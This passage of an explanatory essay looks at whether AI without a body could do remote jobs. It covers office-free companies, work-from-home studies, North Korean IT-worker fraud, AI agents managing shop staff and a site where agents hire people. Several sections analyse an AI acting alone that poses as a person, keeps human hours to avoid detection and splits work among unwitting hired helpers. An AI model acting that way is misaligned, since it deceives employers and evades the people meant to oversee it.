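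People outside the company use the same process, and in 2025 they contributed more than 6,500 merge requests. This is probably the best evidence that written coordination works at scale, because these contributors have no manager at GitLab and many have presumably never met an employee.

Written rules also have drawbacks. In its filings to investors, GitLab warns that its handbook may be inaccurate or out of date, partly because so many people can edit it, and that competitors can read it. It also says that being remote-only may make it harder to preserve its culture and reduce chances to collaborate. Companies list many possible risks in these filings, so the warnings don't show that GitLab has suffered from these problems.

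At Automattic, staff discuss their work on internal blogs and in chat rooms, so people in different time zones can reply when they start work. Remotivated, a directory of remote employers, reports that applicants there first do a paid trial of two to six weeks and that all new staff spend their first two weeks in customer support. A trial lets both sides judge the work itself instead of relying on interviews.

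### Hiring in sixty countries

A company that can hire anywhere still has to employ each person under some country's law. GitLab does this in three ways. It employs some staff directly through its own subsidiaries. Elsewhere, it pays a local firm to act as the *employer of record*, meaning the firm is the legal employer while the person works for GitLab. It also hires some people as independent contractors.

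Outside the United States, GitLab has subsidiaries in 13 countries and a joint venture in China, so in most of the 60 countries where people work for it, it hires through another firm or contracts with individuals. GitLab acknowledges that some of these arrangements may break local law and that some of the contracts may be unenforceable. One job description in its *Global Workforce Strategy* is for a manager who handles problems the outside employers have left unsolved and tells the rest of the company when hiring rules change.

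Keeping a few people in each of many countries seems to be expensive, even if their work is easy to do over a network. Tax and employment law differ in every country, and a team of two needs almost as much legal attention as a team of fifty. GitLab announced a restructuring in May 2026, and Willison (2026), in *GitLab Act 2*, quotes its plan to reduce the number of countries where it has small teams by up to 30 percent. GitLab (2026) later said that it expected to leave 22 countries and cut about 350 jobs, or 14 percent of its workforce, though it is still a remote company.

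### What do they still do in person, or pay others to do?

People at distributed companies still meet in person. In 2023, Automattic told applicants in *How We Work* to expect three to four weeks of travel a year, and the company has held a "Grand Meetup" for its whole staff. eXp runs conferences for its agents, and GitLab holds events for customers. Over 70 percent of GitLab's recurring revenue comes from large companies and public bodies, which often expect a salesperson to visit before they sign a big contract.

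eXp's main physical work is done by its agents. They represented buyers or sellers in about 440,000 home sales in 2025, and someone usually had to open the door, walk round the house with a buyer and notice the damp. eXp has moved the branch office online, but it has 45 agents for every employee, and much of what they do is on the spot. It is therefore a good example of managing physical work remotely, and a poor example of doing without it.

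The law requires some of the physical presence that remains. eXp rents small offices in several places because licensing rules for estate agencies require them. GitLab gives the address of a firm in Wilmington, Delaware, that accepts legal documents on its behalf. Several countries where GitLab has subsidiaries, including Singapore and Australia, require at least one director who lives there. A company can meet these requirements with a few people and addresses, but it can't replace them with software unless governments change the rules.

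Distributed companies also rely on other firms' buildings. GitLab rents computers in data centres from cloud providers, and eXp buys key parts of its online office from outside vendors. GitLab also warns that the equipment in employees' homes may be unreliable or insecure. Although GitLab has no offices, in its 2026 financial year it bought carbon credits to cover 21,086 tonnes of emissions, about eight tonnes per member of staff.

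### Do people get more done at home?

Company filings can't show whether GitLab would do better with an office. Experiments come closer, because researchers can compare similar people working in different places.

Bloom, Liang and colleagues (2015), in *Does Working from Home Work?*, studied call-centre staff at Ctrip, a Chinese travel company. Of the 249 eligible volunteers, those with even-numbered birthdays worked at home four days a week for nine months, while the rest stayed in the office. The home group's performance rose by 13 percent. About nine points came from more minutes worked per shift, since they took fewer breaks and sick days, and four came from more calls per minute. Home workers were half as likely to quit as office staff, but they were promoted less often than office staff who performed equally well.

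Ctrip then let staff choose where to work, and more than half of the volunteers changed their minds. The gain from home working rose to 22 percent, since people who did badly at home tended to return to the office. The experiment is good evidence about individual work that a computer can count, done by volunteers who still came in once a week. James Liang, one of the researchers, also co-founded the company.

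The same company, now called Trip.com, later tested hybrid work on 1,612 graduates in jobs such as engineering, marketing and finance. In *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (2024), Bloom, Han and Liang report that letting people work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays reduced resignations by a third. They found no effect on performance reviews or promotions over the next two years, or on how much code programmers wrote. This supports two days a week at home, but the trial didn't test closing the office.

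Full-time home working has had mixed results. Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023), in *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*, hired data-entry workers in Chennai, India, and randomly assigned them to work at home or in the office. The home group was 18 percent less productive. Two thirds of the gap appeared on the first day, and the rest developed because office workers learned faster. Working from home reduced productivity more for people who preferred it than for people who preferred the office, the opposite of what happened at Ctrip.

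Remote work went better at a Turkish call-centre company, where productivity rose by 10 percent after it went fully remote, mainly because calls were shorter without office noise (Aksoy, Bloom and colleagues, *Remote Work, Employee Mix, and Performance*, 2025). Remote employees who had first trained in person became more productive in the long run and were less likely to leave. The company could also recruit more graduates without raising pay, because it could hire married women and people in small towns who would not have commuted. This was not a randomised experiment, but it is more relevant to distributed companies than the Ctrip study because nobody went back to the office.

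Work that depends on colleagues seems to suffer more. In *Work from Home and Productivity*, Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2023) followed more than 10,000 skilled staff at an Indian technology company before and after it sent them home in 2020. The staff worked longer hours but produced slightly less, so output per hour fell by 8 to 19 percent. They spent more time in meetings and had fewer uninterrupted hours. Some of the fall would probably not have happened in a company that had chosen to work remotely, because these staff all went home at once in a pandemic, often with children at home too.

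### Collaboration and new ideas

A company can keep its output steady for a while and still lose contact between its departments. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang et al., 2022) analysed emails, calendars, messages and calls from 61,182 US employees of Microsoft in the first half of 2020. Some had worked remotely before the pandemic, which made it possible to separate the effect of remote work from that of the pandemic. When everyone went remote, the share of time people spent collaborating with other groups fell by about a quarter. People also talked less in real time and sent more messages.

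The study ended after a few months, so it couldn't show whether these lost contacts did any harm. Microsoft had also built its habits around offices. GitLab tries to solve the same problem by opening most documents to everyone, so a programmer can find out what another team decided without knowing anyone in it.

People come up with slightly fewer new ideas on video calls than in person. Brucks and Levav (2022), in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*, asked 602 people to work in pairs and invent new uses for an everyday product. Pairs in the same room had about 17 ideas on average, compared with about 15 for pairs on video. Video also reduced the number of ideas in an experiment with 1,490 engineers at a telecoms company in five countries. People on video looked at their partner more and at the room less, and Brucks and Levav think this narrowed their thinking. The video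 pairs were no worse at choosing the best idea, so a team could meet in person to come up with ideas and choose between them online.

Research teams show a similar pattern over a much longer period. In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), Lin, Frey and Wu used 20 million research papers and 4 million patents to compare teams in one place with teams spread over several. They called a paper or patent disruptive if later work tended to cite it without also citing the earlier work it was based on. Distant teams were less likely to produce disruptive work, and their members collaborated more on technical tasks than on forming ideas. The projects may explain part of the difference, because scientists often work with distant partners to combine data or equipment for a question they have already chosen. Most of the papers also date from before video calls were common.

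### How unusual are these companies?

There seems to be no official count of companies without offices. About one in nine full-time US employees works entirely from home, but many of them work for companies that also have offices. Hansen and colleagues' count of job adverts doesn't help either, because it combines fully remote and hybrid jobs.

The best-known companies without offices mostly sell software, which customers can receive over a network. Their staff already used computers all day, and many programmers had worked with strangers on free software before any employer asked them to. Hansen and colleagues found that differences in remote work between occupations in 2019 accounted for 61 percent of the differences in 2025, so the pandemic increased remote work mostly where some employers already offered it. eXp shows that a company in another industry can run without offices, but its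 agents would have spent much of their day away from a desk anyway.

The people in these companies are also unusual, because they chose this way of working. In a 2024 study of a large American company's call centres, Emanuel and Harrington found that remote staff answered 12 percent fewer calls per hour than office staff. When the offices closed and everyone worked at home, an 8 percent gap remained, which suggests that less productive people had chosen the remote jobs. GitLab may attract more productive people, since it can recruit skilled programmers in places where few employers compete for them. We therefore can't infer from GitLab's success what would happen if an ordinary insurer closed its offices.

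Some large employers have tried remote work and later reversed the policy. IBM reported in 2009 that 40 percent of its 386,000 employees had no traditional office, but in 2017 it told thousands of them to work in one or leave. IBM was never fully distributed. Small distributed companies that failed or rented an office are much harder to find, because most never published accounts. The surviving examples therefore probably make the model look more reliable than it is.

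### Could a whole economy work this way?

GitLab and Automattic are good evidence that a few thousand people can coordinate skilled work through text and calls for more than a decade, if they can meet occasionally. Both companies employ people in dozens of countries and make products that millions of people use. Nothing in the experiments suggests that such companies must fail, although distance probably makes them somewhat slower to train new staff and somewhat less likely to come up with new ideas.

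An economy could not consist only of companies without offices, because they depend on people who work on site, just as home workers did in 2020. GitLab spends only about 13 percent of its revenue on providing its service, including renting computers and paying support staff, but it would have nothing to sell if nobody ran the data centres.

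## Why is a remote human worker a poor stand-in for an AI without a body?

The staff of a company with no offices do nearly all their work on a screen, so it is easy to suppose that software with the same screen and enough skill could replace them. Many people reason this way about AI in general, partly because economists had already counted the jobs that people could do from home. Call this the *proxy argument*, since it uses a home worker as a proxy for an AI:

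1. People could do about 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home.
2. A person who does a job from home acts only through a computer and a network connection.
3. A digitally confined AI can also act through a computer and a network connection.
4. So an AI as skilled as these workers could do about 37 percent of US jobs.

Some people also treat the number as an upper limit because they assume an AI can't do any part of a job that people must do on site.

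Step 2 is false because a home worker does several things for her job that never pass through the computer. These are easy to miss because they take little time. The ceiling is wrong because an AI can do part of a job. Both mistakes would remain even if AI systems were as skilled as any human.

### What does a home worker do away from the keyboard?

An accountant who works for a firm 200 miles away and almost never visits still relies on having a body and a legal identity. Before she started, she showed the firm her passport, named two former managers who would vouch for her, signed a contract and gave the number of a bank account in her own name. She signed for the laptop that the firm sent by courier. When she signs a client's accounts, she puts her licence at risk, and if the accounts are false, a court can summon her. Once a year she has dinner with her colleagues. All this takes a few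 days a year at most, so Dingel and Neiman had good reason to ignore it in a study of lockdowns.

An AI has no passport, licence or former managers who can vouch for it. It also has no *legal identity*, meaning the law does not recognise it as someone who can own property, make contracts and be held responsible for them. When a software agent buys or signs something, the legal buyer or signatory is the person or company using it.

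How much this matters depends on who runs the AI. If the accounting firm runs it, the firm already has a bank account, a contract with the client and insurance, and it doesn't need references for its own software. Only the licence and the court remain as obstacles. An AI that tried to find work for itself, with no person or company behind it, would lack everything on the list. The proxy argument is a much better guide to what companies could automate than to what an AI could do alone.

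Like people who work from home, an AI would depend on people who work on site, although it would need electricity, chips and data-centre staff rather than food and plumbing. A remote accountant pays for what she needs with her wages and rents her flat in her own name, but an AI acting alone would need someone to hold the contract for the computers it ran on.

### Which barriers remain when the whole job is on a screen?

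Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño recorded four barriers to handing a task to an AI agent: physical, accountability, trust and access. Their index shows that lacking a body is not the only obstacle to an agent taking over most desk jobs. All the work of database designers and administrators is at least partly delegable, but only 6 percent of it is fully delegable. The work of payroll clerks and contact-centre salespeople is also all at least partly delegable, with fully delegable shares of 16 and 43 percent. These figures rest on only 12 to 43 task descriptions per occupation, but they consistently show that most tasks in these jobs still need a person for some step, which is rarely physical.

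An AI without a body would face almost no physical barrier in the duties of a remote job. A database administrator doesn't replace a broken disk, because a technician in the data centre does. But the AI may face a physical barrier in getting the job, for example when an employer wants fingerprints or a drug test. O*NET describes the duties of people who already have a job, so an index built on it leaves out what they had to do to get it.

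An auditor who works from home is still accountable for the accounts and has to sign them. This requirement limits an AI less than one might expect, because an AI could prepare fifty sets of accounts for one licensed person, who would only have to sign them. However, her signature protects people only if she reads the accounts first, and then her reading speed limits the output.

The need for trust is harder to judge. The raters flagged it for about half of the work of managers and professionals but only 18 percent of clerical work. Their rubric refers to trust, care or persuasion in person, and a manager who works from home can already do without some of that. If she tells an employee by video that he is losing his job, he will probably accept that somebody made the decision and can defend it. He may not accept the same news from software. This preference for dealing with a person could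 change, as patients' views of video consultations did. Tests of AI rarely cover trust. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 remote freelance projects and excluded any that required human interaction.

An employer can easily grant access to either an AI or the accountant. But for an AI acting alone, access may be the hardest of the four barriers, because firms open accounts for people whose identity they have checked.

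### What do the North Korean remote workers show?

Like an AI acting alone, North Korea's remote IT workers have skill and a network connection but no recognised right to the job. North Korea has sent thousands of them to find remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names, and its government takes an estimated 85 to 90 percent of what they earn, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). Hiring them can break sanctions law in the United States and elsewhere, so an employer who knew their identity would refuse.

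The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) describes a scheme in which remote IT workers used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies between 2021 and 2024, bringing in over $5 million. It also cites a 2022 government advisory reporting that some such workers earned up to $300,000 a year. The employers included many of the largest American companies, whose ordinary hiring procedures failed to stop the scheme.

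North Koreans working remotely in US tech jobs also needed people inside the country. The security company CrowdStrike, which helped the FBI with its investigation, wrote that American helpers solve problems that are "physical, financial, and legal" (Help Net Security, *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries*, 2026). When an employer mails a laptop to a new hire, somebody at an American address has to receive it. Helpers also set up companies and bank accounts to receive the wages. In Arizona, one woman filled out identity forms for the workers, and a judge ordered her to pay back the $176,850 she had charged them (Fortune, 2025). A Ukrainian man sold the workers stolen American identities, which they used at 40 companies, and was sentenced to five years in prison (Justice Department, *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*).

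Court records show what the helpers cost. The New Jersey figures below come from the April announcement, and the others from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, published in May 2026.

| | New Jersey | New York | Nashville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021–2024 | 2020–2024 | 2022–2023 |
| Companies | More than 100 | More than 64 | At least 4 |
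| Earned from employers | Over $5 million | Over $943,000 | Over $250,000 |
| Paid to helpers | Nearly $700,000, to six people | $89,000, to one of the helpers | $15,100 |
| Helpers' share | About 14% | About 9% | About 6% |
| Cost to employers of legal fees, repairs and checks | At least $3 million | Over $1 million | Over $500,000 |
| Prison sentence | 9 years and nearly 8 years | 18 months | 18 months |

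The identity and address that the workers lacked therefore cost them fairly little, roughly 6 to 14 percent of earnings. But this price is probably too low to last, since few people would knowingly risk nine years in prison for a share of $700,000. The FBI says the workers look for Americans in financial difficulty. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says the first requests seem easy and more follow once a helper is too deeply involved to stop, according to Volz, in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*. The arrangement was also fragile. In Nashville, the helper's role ended when FBI agents searched his home.

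The workers were able to get these jobs but seem to have kept few of them for long. The companies in the New York case paid about $15,000 each on average, perhaps two months of a programmer's salary, and those in the New Jersey case paid about $50,000. Some of the jobs may have been short contracts, and some employers may have fired a worker for poor work without learning who he was.

The FBI reports that some workers increasingly get jobs and then pay freelancers, mostly in South Asia and West Africa, a fraction of the salary to do the work. The freelancers have the skill and the computer, but whoever holds the position keeps the rest of the pay. An AI that could do all of a remote employee's tasks would be in the freelancers' position unless somebody also gave it the job.

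### How good a test is this?

Prosecutions probably exaggerate the workers' dependence on American helpers, because those helpers are the people US police can most easily arrest. Eight of those charged in the New Jersey case were still at large in April 2026. In June 2025 the Justice Department described another case, in which North Koreans working together in the United Arab Emirates got jobs at cryptocurrency businesses in Atlanta and Serbia. It mentioned false identity documents but no helper in the United States. Prosecutors allege that two of the men won their employers' trust, were given projects with access to the companies' funds, and stole over $900,000. The men remain at large. If the allegations are true, they show that an impostor's access can grow with his employer's trust, and that false papers were enough where the employer did not check much.

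The cases also make an AI look more capable than it would be alone, because the North Koreans are people with a state supporting them. One of the New Jersey helpers travelled to China twice to meet his contacts, one of whom was a former classmate. The state trained the workers and organised them in teams. An AI acting alone could send messages to potential helpers, but it would have no former classmates among them and no government to look after its money.

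Employers are responding to North Korean IT workers with more checks, and the workers have had to pay for more help. The FBI now reports that they pay Americans to appear on camera, take part in interviews, and even give fingerprints and urine samples. In *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), published by the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3), several governments recommended that online job platforms strengthen identity checks, for instance by requiring in-person interviews. If most platforms did so, an AI acting alone would need a human stand-in to get almost any job, even one with no physical duties. The FBI also warns that aggressive checks could turn away honest applicants.

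Catching remote workers doesn't undo everything they have done. When the authorities announced the New Jersey case, they seized 29 bank accounts holding only tens of thousands of dollars, out of more than $5 million. The workers had no authority to be in their employers' systems, but access was enough to get the money out of the country and to copy export-controlled files from a defence contractor. Courts could recover money from the helpers, whom they could reach, but not from the workers.

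### What can an AI do that no home worker can?

A full-time remote worker covers 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an AI that ran continuously at the same speed would do the work of about four people. A company that runs an AI can also start another copy whenever it has the computing power. A firm that wants ten more accountants has to recruit and train each of them, while a copy of an AI starts with everything the original had learned. Copies also share the original's mistakes. Ten accountants might misread a new tax rule in different ways and catch each other's errors, but ten copies would probably all misread it in the same way.

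These advantages depend on the AI being open about what it is. A company that openly uses an AI wants it to run all night, but an AI that posed as a person would have to keep roughly to one person's hours and output to avoid suspicion. The governments' alert lists unnaturally long working hours and signs that several people are using one account as reasons to suspect a worker.

One person also rarely has many specialisms. Mazeika and colleagues took their projects from 23 categories of freelance work, including architecture, game development and data analysis. No freelancer would bid for work in all of them, but a single AI system could at least attempt it. This matters most for work that crosses specialisms. A small exporter with a question about Portuguese customs law may need a lawyer, a translator and an accountant, who have to explain things to one another. A system with all three skills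 could skip those explanations, although the exporter would still need a lawyer if the answer had to stand up in court.

The largest omission in comparing an AI to a remote worker is the computer work within jobs that people can't do from home. A nurse spends part of her shift on records, but a hospital would be unlikely to hire a remote worker to write up four minutes of notes after each patient, because passing on the details would take longer than writing them. An agent connected to the records system can do this work in small pieces on every shift.

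### What would a better measure count?

The remote-worker proxy is still a reasonable first guide to which occupations AI could affect most. It identifies nearly the same occupations as measures of exposure to AI, and it correctly excludes roofers, whose main duties require a body. It is least misleading when a company gives its own software the same access and authority as its employees.

A better measure would count the hours of computer work in every job and subtract the hours that need a human. Suppose a town has an accounting firm with ten staff and a hospital with 100 nurses, all working 40 hours a week. The accountants could do all their work from home, and they spend 90 percent of their hours at a computer. The nurses can't work from home, and they spend 30 percent of their hours at one. Together, the accountants need 60 hours a week for clients who want to deal with a person and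 30 hours to check and sign what an AI has prepared. The nurses together need 120 hours a week to check their records.

| Hours a week | Accountants | Nurses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work | 400 | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| Work in jobs feasible from home | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Work at a computer | 360 | 1,200 | 1,560 |
| Dealing with clients, checking and signing | 90 | 120 | 210 |
| Work an AI could take over | 270 | 1,080 | 1,350 |

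By the proxy argument, an AI could do all of the accountants' work and none of the nurses', or 9 percent of the total. By the better measure, it could do about two thirds of the accountants' work and a quarter of the nurses', or 31 percent of the total. The proxy therefore underestimates how much of the town's work an AI could do, even though it overestimates the figure for the accounting firm. Real economies have a far larger share of office workers than this town, so the gap would be smaller, and where most people work in offices the proxy could be too high overall.

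The delegability index's figure of 29.5 percent for world employment is the closest existing estimate of this kind, but the index doesn't measure what an AI would need to get the work. For an AI acting alone, a measure would also have to record whether the employer checks identity, who receives the pay and who is responsible for mistakes.

The least certain number in the table is the time spent on checking. If the accountants needed an hour to check each hour of an AI's work, they would save no time by using it. If they stopped checking and only signed, the AI could take over nearly 30 more hours a week, but a client or the tax office would be the first to notice its mistakes.

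## How much physical work can be directed from a computer?

Suppose a courier company has one dispatcher, 40 drivers and 9 depot staff, all working the same hours. The dispatcher decides which van collects each parcel and when. She can do her whole job from a computer at home, and the others can do none of theirs that way. People could therefore do only 2 percent of the company's work through a computer, but that 2 percent includes directing the rest.

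Performing work means doing the task oneself, while directing it means deciding what other people or machines do, when they do it and sometimes how. Directing people relies on skills they already have. A dispatcher needs to give a driver only an address, because the driver knows how to drive and where to park. Someone who had never repaired a pump would need instructions for each step.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an AI agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving, moving objects and dealing with others face to face. Hiring does give an agent access to these kinds of action, but it doesn't add to the total supply of labour. If every driver in town is busy, a dispatcher can send them to different addresses but can't get many more parcels delivered.

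### Software that manages people

Software already does much of the dispatcher's job. When a passenger orders a car through a ride-hailing app, the app offers the trip to a nearby driver, who has a few seconds to accept. It then gives him the route, records his time and asks the passenger to rate him. A driver whose rating stays low can lose access to the app. Delivery apps work similarly. In many warehouses, a handheld scanner directs a worker to the next shelf and counts the items she picks per hour. People at these companies still set the prices, targets and penalties.

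*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to do some or all of the work human managers once did. The OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 such tools.

| Share of firms using tools that | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct workers | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
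| Evaluate workers | About 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Do at least one of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |

These figures are high partly because the definition is broad, as the OECD acknowledges. A program that draws up the weekly rota is enough.

Surveys of workers give much lower figures. According to *A new world of work*, by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, computer programs allocate tasks to 16 percent of European workers, monitor the performance of 17 percent and set the work schedules of 10 percent. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found in *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* that 10 to 20 percent of workers in Germany and Spain were subject to digital monitoring or algorithmic management.

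The two kinds of survey can both be right because one counts firms and the other counts workers. If a company with 1,000 staff uses software to direct 50 people in its warehouse, it counts as one adopting firm, but only 5 percent of its workers are affected. Worker surveys are therefore a better measure of how much work software directs, but they don't show how much of that work is physical. Eurofound found that software allocated tasks and monitored performance most often in financial services, where the people it directs mostly sit at screens.

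Counts of platform workers, who get their jobs through an app or website, have a similar problem. *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (Dragstra, 2026) cites a World Bank estimate of between 154 and 435 million people in 2023. That estimate covers online gig work, such as freelance design and data entry, so it doesn't measure how many drivers and couriers take instructions from an app.

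A new treaty may lead to better figures, because countries that ratify it will have to decide who counts as a platform worker. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The treaty's standards cover areas including pay, safety and algorithmic management.

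### AI agents as managers

Ride-hailing software follows rules that people wrote for one kind of job. A few companies have tried giving an AI agent a more general instruction and letting it find workers itself.

According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired two full-time staff, whom it manages through email, a phone line and security cameras. The company also set up a café in Stockholm under another agent, Mona. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona applied for the permits, worked out that it needed baristas, advertised on job sites and interviewed baristas by phone.

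Andon Labs' co-founder admitted that people had signed the lease for its AI-run shop in San Francisco and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The company, not the AI agent, legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. These details make it hard to accept the company's claim, reported by Lichtenberg in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), that such businesses run without a single human decision-maker.

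People also stepped in when one of the shop's workers arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its records for the policy and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. The agent had access to nearly everything in the shop but little authority of its own, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

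Neither business had made a profit when journalists last reported on them. The shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026). By early May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, much of which had gone on one-off costs, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Two small shops are weak evidence about whether AI management can be profitable, but better evidence that an agent can recruit people and get them to do physical work for months, as long as a company acts as the employer.

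### A marketplace for hired hands

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people more directly. An agent connected to the site can search for people by location and hourly rate, post a task and pay through the site, which holds the money until the work is done. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes early tasks that included collecting a parcel, reviewing a restaurant and holding up a sign that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign".

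RentAHuman claimed 539,000 sign-ups within two weeks and 776,000 by July. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (Jurist, 2026) reports the later figure. The site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but its home page doesn't show how many tasks have been completed. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that in March the site's co-founder put the number of completed jobs at about 5,500, fewer than one for every hundred people registered at the time.

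The only independent count suggests that few of these jobs were both physical and ordered by an AI. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 public listings on 20 February. Workers could do about 92 percent of them remotely, which leaves roughly 25 that had to be done in a particular place. About a third of the 303 came through a connection for programs, and the rest through the ordinary web page. A person may have been giving the instructions even for that third. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no record of a hired worker, so the true number may have been lower.

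These listings date from the site's third week, and use may have grown since. But the site was clearly short of employers, not workers, since the 303 listings had drawn almost 51,000 applications. According to Becher, a Wired reporter who offered his services heard almost nothing from agents, even after cutting his rate to $5 an hour. He also thought that people were closely managing some of the supposedly autonomous agents to promote their own startups.

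### Machines run over a network

A computer can also direct machines. Industrial control systems read sensors and operate pumps, valves, motors and switches in factories and utilities. Operators of water networks and wind farms often run unstaffed sites from distant control rooms. Rio Tinto, a mining company, supervises driverless trucks and trains in north-western Australia from Perth, roughly 1,500 kilometres away.

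| Machine | What can be done at a distance | What people still do on site |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps, valves and power equipment | Nearly all routine running | Inspections, repairs and some restarts |
| Container cranes at automated ports | Most of each lift | Locking containers in place, repairs |
| Driverless trucks and taxis | Setting routes and helping when the vehicle is unsure, as software does most of the driving | Charging or refuelling, cleaning, recovery, repairs |
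| Large uncrewed aircraft | Most or all of the flight | Fuelling, loading and maintenance, and sometimes take-off and landing |
| Laboratories that run experiments sent in as code | Any experiment that the installed instruments support | Loading samples, restocking chemicals, clearing faults |

The share of physical work that can be directed from a computer depends on whether we count machines' hours or people's. Suppose a pumping station runs all year and a crew visits for two hours a week. The station is unstaffed almost 99 percent of the time, but all the crew's hours are on site. If the crew stopped coming, the station might run for months before it failed, whereas an aircraft that nobody refuelled would stop after one flight.

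These machines are also unusual because their owners paid to connect them and arranged the surroundings to suit them. An automated port, for example, keeps people out of the area where its cranes work. Most physical equipment has no such connection. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson joked to Fortune that "there's no API for a coffee maker", meaning that a program can't operate one. The café therefore needed baristas, even though a machine already does part of their job. Nobody seems to have counted what share of the world's machines accept instructions over a network.

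### What limits direction at a distance?

People can refuse an instruction, question it or report it. According to the company's own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the agent ordered 120 eggs in the café's first week although there was no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, the agent suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The staff later put the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Their objections limited the agent's control but also improved its management, since workers who obeyed every instruction would have put the eggs in the oven.

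Whether people refuse or report a job depends on how much they know about it. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that had used the connection for programs, so its workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. A person given one small piece of a larger job may see nothing in it to object to. But splitting a job this way makes it harder to carry out, because somebody has to fit the pieces together, and people who don't know the purpose can't correct a bad plan.

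Physical work is also hard to check remotely. On RentAHuman, workers usually prove they have done a task by uploading a photo with a time or location attached. That is enough to confirm a parcel delivery, but it doesn't show whether a repaired boiler will leak next week. Sending a second person to inspect the boiler costs money, and that person may also be wrong.

Physical work is also slow, even when instructions arrive quickly. If the café's agent misses a bakery's daily deadline, the café has no sandwiches the next day. Delays like this limit how soon an agent can finish one project more than how many it can run at once, because it can direct many people in parallel.

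Robots could remove some of these limits, but few are suited to the work. Factories use millions of industrial robots, most of them fixed in place and repeating a narrow set of movements. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) treats these robots as a lasting capacity for physical action rather than as autonomous agents. Robots that can do varied work in ordinary kitchens, homes and building sites are still scarce in 2026. Petersson expects AI to be "bottlenecked by physical labour", according to NDTV, although his company has an incentive to be optimistic about what agents can run.

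### Does directed work raise the reachable share?

Counting directed work raises the share of the economy that can be carried out through a computer, but the size of the increase depends almost entirely on what counts as directed. If a job counts whenever the worker could take instructions by message, nearly all paid work qualifies, including roofing. That was already close to true when managers gave orders by telephone. If a job counts only when software already allocates its tasks, the share in Europe is about 16 percent, and much of that is office work. The most useful definition would include work that someone could both order and check from a distance, and that workers would accept on those terms, but nobody has measured how much work meets it.

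Even a good count of the work directed from computers would not measure how much an AI could produce by directing people. Suppose an AI replaced the courier company's dispatcher, and its better routes let the same drivers deliver 10 percent more parcels. The AI would direct 98 percent of the company's work, but it would contribute only the extra 10 percent plus the dispatcher's saved hours. The share of work it could disrupt is closer to 98 percent, since a bad dispatcher could send every van to the wrong address until the drivers noticed.

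Existing data are poorly suited to this question. Analysts have not rated O*NET's tasks by whether someone else could direct them remotely. Surveys of algorithmic management count firms or workers rather than hours, and they group software that suggests a rota with software that times every movement. The data on AI agents are even more limited. Gondauri and Batiashvili write that comparable data on the tasks firms delegate to AI are not yet available globally.

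Adding up the hours that each person directs would also count some hours more than once, because a dispatcher, a depot manager and a customer who changes the delivery time may all direct the same hour of a driver's work. A survey could avoid this by asking workers who or what decides what they do next, whether that person or program is on site, and how anyone checks the result.

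## How far does work that needs a body limit what digital work can produce?

A courier company with 40 drivers would deliver hardly any more parcels if it hired a thousand more dispatchers but no more drivers, whereas a translation agency that gained a thousand more translators could sell far more translations. How much an economy would gain from a huge supply of digital work depends on which of these companies it resembles more. Economists express this with the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which measures how easily one thing can replace another.

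If margarine becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to butter and shoppers respond by buying about 20 percent more margarine for every pack of butter, the elasticity of substitution between the two is about 2. For bicycle frames and wheels it is close to 0, because each frame needs two wheels whatever their price.

If the elasticity is above 1, people spend a larger share of their money on whatever becomes cheaper, and if it is below 1, they spend a smaller share. Epoch AI gives a historical example of each. Powered looms and spinning machines made British cloth much cheaper, and textiles grew into a key part of the economy. Machines also made farming far more productive, but US agriculture shrank to 1 or 2 percent of GDP because people with plenty of food spend their extra money on other things.

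### A worked example

To estimate what would happen if AI did all remote work, Epoch AI uses a standard production function:

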